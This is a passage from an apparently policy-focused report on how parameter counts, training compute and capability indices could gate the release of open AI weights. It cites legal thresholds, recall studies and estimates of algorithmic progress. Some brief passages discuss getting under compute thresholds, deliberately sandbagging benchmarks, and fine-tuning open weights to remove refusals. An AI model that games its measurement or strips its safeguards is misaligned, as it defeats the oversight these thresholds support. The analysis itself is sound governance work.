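The result is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give a factor of 20. Tracking the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones gives a central estimate of 9.

Scher used a simpler method and got the highest figures. For each level of Artificial Analysis' index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and a weighted average was close to 60.

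The difference is partly because Scher included distilled models, which Ho, Denain and colleagues left out. Scher included them because developers who are catching up will use existing models to train new ones. That makes Scher's question closer to the one that matters for a size limit, which is how soon anyone can build a model under the limit that has a known capability.

The individual lines are erratic, however, with rates from 2 to about 30,000 a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Training methods almost certainly didn't improve that much in a week. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

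In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave a personal best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

#### Progress depends on the starting point

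Compute estimates have a problem similar to the one with the reference models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total.

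Most of the gains researchers could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer architecture that GPT-2 and its successors use, and Chinchilla's balance between model size and amount of training text. Progress therefore looks rapid when researchers compare each new model with an LSTM, but can look close to zero when they compare it with a later design.

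Their results also imply that developers with little compute have gained much less than the usual estimates suggest. This is tentative, because the experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP and the team extrapolated the results to about 10²³. Small models may still have improved quickly, since a developer can spend a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more text.

### What slower progress would mean for a size limit

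A rough conversion shows how much the disagreement matters for a limit on parameters. Suppose developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter, r, the same. Then D = rN, and the estimate C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 6rN²

Size is then proportional to the square root of compute. If the compute for a given capability falls by a factor of 9 in a year, the size falls by a factor of 3. Applied to the estimates above, this gives:

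| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in size | What a 10B limit admits after a year | Time to cover GPT-2's range of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.7× | 17B | 58 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 2.4× | 24B | 34 months |
| Anson Ho, best guess | 10× | 3.2× | 32B | 26 months |
| Scher, median | 16× | 4× | 40B | 22 months |
| Scher, average | 60× | 7.7× | 77B | 15 months |
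| Xiao and colleagues, published version | – | 10.8× | 108B | 13 months |

The fourth column gives the size needed for the same capability when the limit was set. The first five rows probably understate how fast size falls, because developers have been training on more tokens per parameter. The extra text raises density but uses some of the compute saved, which helps explain why the last row shows the fastest decline.

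The evidence therefore supports revising a size limit regularly much more strongly than it supports any particular doubling time. Even at the slowest central estimate, a limit of 10 billion parameters would, after one year, admit models as capable as a 17-billion-parameter model from when the limit was set. After two years, it would admit the equivalent of a 28-billion-parameter model.

No trend of this kind can continue at every size. If capability density doubled every 3.5 months, in two years a model with 86 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, would match today's best 10-billion-parameter model, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that below some size, models probably can't become strong general agents however well developers distill them. A limit below that size could last for a long time, at least for risks that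 require such an agent, but nobody has established what that size is.

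## Stored facts: the part of capability that still follows size

A model's size still predicts fairly well how many facts it can recall. Inkling-Small, for example, matched the much larger Inkling at reasoning but recalled far fewer facts. Theory gives reason to expect such gaps to last, and tests of many open-weight models support this.

### Why a fact takes up space

A model can work out that 17 × 23 is 391 even if that product never appeared in its training text. But its weights have to contain the year a particular small museum opened, unless the model can infer it from other things it has learned.

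Information theory gives the space this takes. Picking out one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses the example of a founding year. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and the exact year takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. No improvement in training can reduce that number. If each weight holds at most k bits, a model that has stored F bits of such facts must have

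N ≥ F / k

parameters. A large model may still know little if its training was poor. For a size limit, the useful implication is that a small model cannot know more than a certain amount.

### How much a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured k by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They calculated the least information each model must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. For several architectures, k was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances it was about 1 bit, so models store rarer facts less efficiently.

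*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

The more recent *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) found that its larger models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, which is close to the earlier figure. The study searched for the smallest model that could memorize a given number of random facts perfectly. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grew far more slowly than the number of facts, and 4,617 of them were enough for 49,920 facts. This does not contradict the earlier results, because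 the embedding table had a separate row for every entity and by that point contained 99% of all parameters.

### The ceiling for a 9B model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B can store at most

9 × 10⁹ × 2 = 18 × 10⁹ bits

or 2.25 gigabytes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer take about 47 bits together, so the model would have room for the details of about 380 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Their estimate is rough, but it suggests that a 9B model could in principle hold more than both.

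Real models fall short of this because they also have to store grammar and skills, and because most facts are rare in their training data. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text was filler, and the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. When the useful passages began with a marker, the models stored half as much as without filler. Two models of the same size can therefore differ tenfold in what they store because of how the developer labeled the text. Rounding the weights of finished models to 8 bits, which shrinks the file, did not reduce their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

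The ceiling also limits only how much a model can store, not which facts it stores. Someone could use a small part of a 9B model's capacity to store a great deal about one dangerous subject.

### Testing models on obscure facts

Bojie Li tested how closely recall follows size in real models, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest ask for things like the capital of Portugal. Many of the harder ones ask when a little-known institution was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Li set the tiers using six reference models of increasing strength, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of them could answer.

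Li then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The fitted line puts a 9B model at about 39% and a 900B model at about 71%, and it accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, a model with 32 experts stored nearly as much as a dense model of the same total size, though it used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

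#### Recall has barely improved at a given size

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, by fitting

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ t

where t is the release date in months. If the densing law held for these questions, with capability density doubling every 3.5 months, β₂ would be 0.0129, or about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 models the estimate was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

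The interval is consistent with either no progress or slow progress. At its upper end, the size needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months. A size limit meant to restrict factual recall might therefore still need revision, though much less often than one meant to restrict reasoning.

Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | Models | R² with size | Gain per month at the same size |
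|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less its scores follow size and the faster they rise over time. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gained about 24 points a year. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, but it is valuable because Li did not help choose the questions.

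Longer reasoning greatly improved the gpt-oss models' scores on GPQA Diamond, but it does much less for recall. It can only help a model retrieve facts it has already learned. On Li's questions, reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models, with effects ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.

### How strong is the link?

Li's choice of questions probably makes the link with size look stronger than it is. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a weaker reference model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. That can mean a question is ambiguous, but a small model has sometimes stored a fact that a larger one hasn't, and the filter removes those cases too. On the remaining questions, a stronger reference model never did worse than a weaker one, so the filter itself produces part of the result.

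A separate study without this filter also found a strong link. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated service to check whether the references were real and the details correct. Size accounted for 79% of the variation in average quality among 16 dense models, and total size accounted for 71% among 28 models that included mixtures of experts. (Smith co-founded the checking service. The other authors tested it against human reviewers and found that it never accepted an invented reference.)

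Smith and colleagues also measured how much the topic matters. With P as the parameter count in billions and S as the number of scholarly works on the topic, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. According to this formula, if one topic has ten times as much literature as another, a model with about half as many parameters can recall it equally well. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. A small model may therefore know a well-documented dangerous subject better than a large model knows an obscure harmless one.

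Refusals are another problem, because Li counts them as failures to answer, which makes a cautious model appear less knowledgeable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. On Li's line, the gap between their scores would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size, but most of the gap may come from caution. If a model's weights are open, a misuser can train it to stop refusing, and it may then answer more questions correctly than its score suggested.

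Even without refusals, individual models can be far from the line. Li's 90% interval for a model's size, estimated from its score, extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B did as well as a typical model with 490 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, did only as well as a typical 18B model. If these two were released in order of size, the model that recalled far more facts would come out first.

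### The dispute over closed models

Li's paper drew wide attention because it also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced the analysis and published a critique, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, on the forum LessWrong.

They found a mistake in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and small models guess so often that many of their scores should have been negative. According to the paper, Li left negative tier scores as they were, but the code raised them to zero. This narrowed the gap between small and large models, so each additional point seemed to require a much larger increase in size. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted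 only Greenland, though there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, R² fell to 0.82, and the margin of error grew to a factor of 5.7 each way. They did not put much trust in the new estimate either, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable for such estimates.

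In the revised paper, Li stopped penalizing wrong answers, removed 89 ambiguous questions and gave ranges for the closed models' sizes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. None of these figures is reliable enough for an outsider to depend on, especially since only a couple of the open models Li used for comparison are that large.

The criticism has less effect on the findings that matter for staged release, because a developer already knows the size of its own model. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that recall rises with size, that it has not noticeably improved over time at a given size, and that total parameters predict it better than active ones. They thought the advantage of total parameters was partly an artifact, because active counts varied too little across the sample to reveal much. They also objected to Li's claim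 to have "falsified" the densing law, which was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts. Their objection seems right, and Li's result is compatible with the law.

### Which harms depend on recall

Size may still help predict harms that depend on a model recalling many rare details. A model that remembers little-known people could help a fraudster choose and deceive targets, and one that remembers the quirks of uncommon industrial equipment could help a saboteur. A larger model is likely to know more of both. Even for these harms, size is mainly useful before training, because a developer can test a finished model by asking it questions. Li found that 200 questions, mostly from the third tier, provide most of the full test's information.

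Size is a much weaker guide to harms that depend on reasoning, programming or persistence over a long task. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on building attacks without any change in size. Many serious harms probably require both factual recall and these other abilities. Someone developing a weapon might need an obscure fact at one step and a lot of troubleshooting at the next, and a model that scores low on recall might still help with the troubleshooting.

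Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, go further and claim that performance on some security tasks peaks at a middle size. Detecting an attack often means noticing something odd in the input. They argue that larger models infer what normal input should look like so well that they internally correct the oddity and lose the warning sign. In one family of models, the internal representations of normal and malicious web inputs did move closer together as size increased.

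The evidence for a peak is weak. It comes from twelve models on one benchmark, and Tan and colleagues fitted one of the models separately because it had special security training. A few well-trained, medium-sized models could produce the same curve. The theory doesn't establish a peak either. Its formula multiplies a model's knowledge by the share of the warning signal it retains, but Tan and colleagues assume this product instead of deriving it. The tasks also involve assessing material such as code and system logs, so a peak would be weak evidence of which models are best at carrying out attacks.

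### Looking facts up instead

A model doesn't need to store a fact that is in the text it is given. Mallen et al. (2023), cited by both Li and Smith et al., found that models were unreliable on little-known subjects when they relied on their parameters alone, and that retrieving relevant text helped. Smith et al. recommend retrieval for very rare facts because making models large enough to store them would be extremely expensive.

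Small models can also be good at using the text they retrieve, as Qwen3.5-9B's lead over gpt-oss-120b on long documents suggests. Retrieval doesn't require an internet connection, because a misuser could keep the model, English Wikipedia and a collection of technical papers on a laptop. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, which comes to 27 gigabytes at six bytes a word. A 9B model takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

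Documents also help with invented answers, a problem that size doesn't reliably fix. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult questions and found that larger open-weight models generally recalled more facts but were not consistently less likely to invent an answer when they didn't know one. When wrong answers counted against a model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 did better than some larger models. Someone with the source can check whether a detail is real, which may be impossible for someone relying on a large model's memory.

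Neither Li nor Smith and colleagues tested the models on the same questions with and without search, so their results can't show how much of the recall gap search would close. Search is unlikely to close all of it. Artificial Analysis points out that a model has to know what to search for. If a user mentions "MCP" in a question about AI tools, a model that has never learned of the Model Context Protocol may look up the wrong thing. A large model can also connect a problem to an obscure fact that neither the user nor a smaller model would think to look for.

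## Training compute as the measure

Parameter count leaves out how much text a developer used to train a model. Training compute, roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, includes it, so a developer can't get under a compute limit by shrinking a model and training it for longer.

EU law has already made this change once. The AI Act's introductory text describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced that description with a working criterion of 10²³ FLOP, roughly what developers spend on a billion-parameter model with plenty of data. (By the estimate above, that means about 17 trillion tokens.) The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one number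 that developers can estimate fairly easily. Two of the unnamed models behind the figure show the difference:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Over a billion parameters? | Over 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8B | 3.3T | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| 0.6B | 36T | 1.3 × 10²³ | No | Yes |

Training compute can also be estimated early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment. Developers, however, have to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate its total compute before it begins.

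### The thresholds in law

The four compute thresholds that matter most in late 2026 are two in the EU, one in California's SB 53 and one in New York's RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two state laws.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
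| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report at or before deployment and incident reports; for companies with revenue over $500 million, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
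| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for most incident reports (72 hours instead of 15 days) | January 2027 |

These thresholds trigger duties but do not define release stages. A developer whose model crosses one does not have to start with selected partners, wait a set time or keep the weights private. In the EU, it can still publish the weights of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, although it loses the exemptions that other open models get. The duties may not depend on release, since *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act can cover models a company only uses internally.

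New York came closest to setting a condition on release. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed this ban in March 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate individual models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. A restriction could stop a planned release of weights but could not undo a release that had already happened.

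Even the 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

### Does more compute mean more risk?

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They propose compute as an initial filter, a low-effort way to pick out the few models that need closer examination. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk even when used as a filter.

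Heim and Koessler's central premise is that more compute usually lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier. They concede that each of these correlations is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Hooker replies that the link between compute and capability is getting weaker because better data, better training methods and distillation let small models beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. But this evidence mostly compares parameter counts, and developers have also been training small models with more compute, so some of the evidence weakens the case for measuring capability by size rather than the case for measuring it by compute.

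One of Hooker's examples shows how much. Meta's Llama 3 8B, by Hooker's account, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had released the year before. The institute trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

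Falcon is 22.5 times as large but took only about 5 times as much compute, so comparing compute instead of parameter count removes much of the error, though it still ranks the two models in the wrong order. The rest of the gap comes from factors that 6ND omits, such as the quality of the training text.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a filter can be useful despite some mistakes of this kind if it catches the models that matter most. Small models sometimes outperform larger ones, it says, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish weights, because an open model can spread a dangerous ability widely without being the first to have it.

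### Can developers get around a limit?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to manipulate because, with a given training recipe, a developer who cuts compute also loses capability. By contrast, a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark. Heim and Koessler regard better recipes as ordinary progress, not evasion. For a release decision, however, the reason a capable model falls below the compute threshold does not matter.

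Hooker objects that the rules of 2024 did not define what to count. A US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. The rules also did not make clear how to treat mixtures of experts, merged models and training in several stages.

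The Commission's 2025 guidelines settle many of these questions. Developers count the operations they actually perform, at any numerical precision, and include the training of any models they merge. For a mixture of experts, this means using active parameters in the formula. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, comes to

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

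which is just above the EU line before any post-training. With all 975 billion parameters in the formula, the result would be 2.6 × 10²⁶, above California's line too. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in either direction, so a developer could honestly estimate Inkling's compute at 0.9 × 10²⁵ and conclude that it falls below the threshold.

### Training that uses little compute and changes a lot

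Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the initial run through a huge body of text. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14%. They also noted that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

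The EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, and the California and New York definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cooley notes that post-training could therefore push a model over a threshold. Counting this compute closes a gap in the definition, but the total can still understate how much post-training improves a model. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using another 1% of that compute, the official total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the model may perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

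The two addressed this by arguing that post-training improves every model, so it is unlikely to lift one past rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training. That may still be true of such large gaps, but release decisions often involve smaller ones. GLM-5.3 had the same pre-training compute as GLM-5.2 but was far better at building attacks.

Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, which makes total training compute larger but harder to interpret, because the total counts reinforcement learning and pre-training operations as equivalent. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, researchers derived the known scaling laws from pre-training. Those laws don't show how much capability another 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would add, and the answer probably depends on the tasks.

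Compute spent after training is even harder to include. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it by running it for longer. This has limits, because older models eventually stop benefiting from more computation. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. But any threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself, and with open weights the developer can neither observe nor limit that use.

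*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats longer reasoning, distillation and cheap fine-tuning as three separate ways in which capability can grow without a matching increase in counted compute. A developer can combine all three, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling-Small.

### Where to put the line

Hooker points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. To justify a threshold, a regulator would have to know at what scale dangerous abilities appear, but researchers can predict a model's loss much better than its specific abilities. Heim and Koessler defend the thresholds as precautionary. Regulators know only that models above a threshold might be dangerous, and they can move it as they learn more.

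It is unclear whether a training-compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 10²³ in 2026, the level at which the EU considers a model merely general-purpose. But cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

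The Commission has been slow to choose. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

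Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index that includes more than compute. This would keep their workload predictable, but a relative threshold would suit release decisions less well, because a model does not become harmless when better ones outrank it. If a model can help someone build a cyberattack, its weights become safer to publish only when defenses improve or equivalent help is already available.

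### Should a student's total include its teacher?

A distilled student model benefits from its teacher's compute, which its own training run does not include. Under the EU guidelines, a developer counts the compute for running the teacher to generate private synthetic data, including any data it discards, but does not have to count the compute for training the teacher.

Running the teacher can cost more than training the student. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter of the teacher, and training on it takes about 6 per active parameter of the student. If the teacher writes m tokens for every one the developer keeps, the ratio of the two costs is

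2 × N_teacher × m / (6 × N_student)

With a teacher the size of Inkling (41 billion active parameters) and a student the size of Inkling-Small (12 billion), generating the synthetic data takes about 1.1 times as much compute as training on it if the developer keeps every sample. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, as in the Commission's own example, generation takes about 11 times as much compute as training. However, publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, so if someone publishes the data first, a developer can train on it without counting the compute used to generate it.

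Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on whether its teacher's training is counted. Inkling's pre-training alone exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Inkling-Small's own pre-training would need about 139 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, three times as many as Inkling's, so the model is very probably below it unless its post-training used an enormous amount of compute. Adding Inkling's training compute would put Inkling-Small above the threshold. The two models perform about equally well overall.

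This is a reason to count the teacher's compute, but doing so would create a different error. Every student of Inkling would start with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, even a tiny one that had learned only to sort email. Developers who distill from another company's hosted model also usually don't know how much compute it took to train.

As a compromise, New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fourteenth of the law's main threshold. The 2026 amendments removed the distillation provision.

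For a release decision, it seems best to keep the student's training compute as a separate total and record the teacher as an additional warning sign. A student with a highly capable teacher deserves early testing even if its own training used little compute. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would hide which of them caused the concern.

### Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for improvements in training recipes, and it works like effective parameter size. If a reference recipe reaches a score of g(C) with C training operations, a model that scores S has an effective compute of g⁻¹(S), regardless of how much compute its developer used.

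The formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues, in which capability is k ln F + b for a model trained with F operations, gives a simple version. If the reference recipe has quality b₀, then

effective compute = F × e^((b − b₀)/k)

A year of progress in training recipes is estimated to multiply effective compute by about 6. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the previous year's standard.

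Heim and Koessler consider effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in training recipes, most suitable for use inside companies, which can use it to decide when to test a model. In early versions of their safety policies, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities again whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If training compute grows fourfold a year and recipes improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, which means about 4.6 rounds of testing a year for OpenAI, 2.3 for Anthropic and 1.8 for Google DeepMind. A threshold based on actual compute would not trigger a new test when a better recipe produced a stronger model with the same compute.

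Nobody can calculate g⁻¹(S) without S, so a developer has to measure the new model's performance to find out how good the recipe is. Before training, effective compute is a forecast based on earlier models, and after training it is a performance score converted into FLOP. Heim and Koessler conclude that it can track risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. If that measure is loss, effective compute reveals little about specific dangers, and if it is a benchmark, developers can game effective compute in the same ways as the benchmark.

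The conversion also adds error, because the yearly factor of 6 could be anything from 4 to 20, depending on which Llama models are used for it. Under a rule to test after every fourfold increase, the lowest figure would mean one test a year and the highest would mean two. That range is tolerable for a testing schedule, since an unnecessary test wastes only time and money, but it would be a poor basis for deciding to publish weights, which can't be undone.

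### Compute as a measure for release stages

A measure used to stage releases should rise with risk, be available before release and be hard to game. Training compute tracks risk better than parameter count because it reflects longer training, but it distinguishes GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 only by the compute used in post-training. It also doesn't show whether a model is better at chemistry or at hacking.

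Training compute's main strength as a measure is its availability, but the figure covers only the developer's own version of a model, and people will modify open weights. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than it takes to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

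How easily a developer can game a measure depends on who can check the figure. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but no one can tell from them how many tokens the developer used or how much synthetic data it discarded. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. That works less well when a developer has its own data centers or builds on several other companies' models.

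*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Publishing weights is such a decision. Developers can reasonably use compute to decide which models to test first and how much to budget for the tests, as long as they still test any low-compute model that had a strong teacher model or shows unexpectedly good results.

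## General capability scores as the measure

Effective compute is a performance score converted into FLOP, so a developer could skip the conversion and define release stages by performance. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. It puts a 7-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter model on the same scale without using their size or training compute.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

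The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Few models have results on most of the benchmarks, because testers rarely run a new model on an old, easy test or an old model on a test it would fail completely. A plain average would therefore compare models on different tests.

Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model m has an ability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

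expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

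None of these numbers is known at the start, so Epoch AI has to estimate them together. Suppose two models take two benchmarks and get these scores:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

If s is the score as a fraction, the formula can be rearranged to

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

The left side is about 1 for model A and 2 for model B on benchmark X, and about −2 for A and 0 for B on benchmark Y. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can give X a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A then has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 2. For Y, these abilities give α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0, so Y has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2.

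A score on benchmark Y alone is now enough to place a third model on the scale. If the model scores 88%, then 2(C − 2) = 2, so its ability, C, is 3. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on X.

Four scores are just enough to determine every number in this example. Real data contain many more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits them all. Epoch AI therefore calculates a range of plausible values for each model, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

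### Small and large models on the index

These values come from the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180B | 111.7 | 103.6–118.6 |
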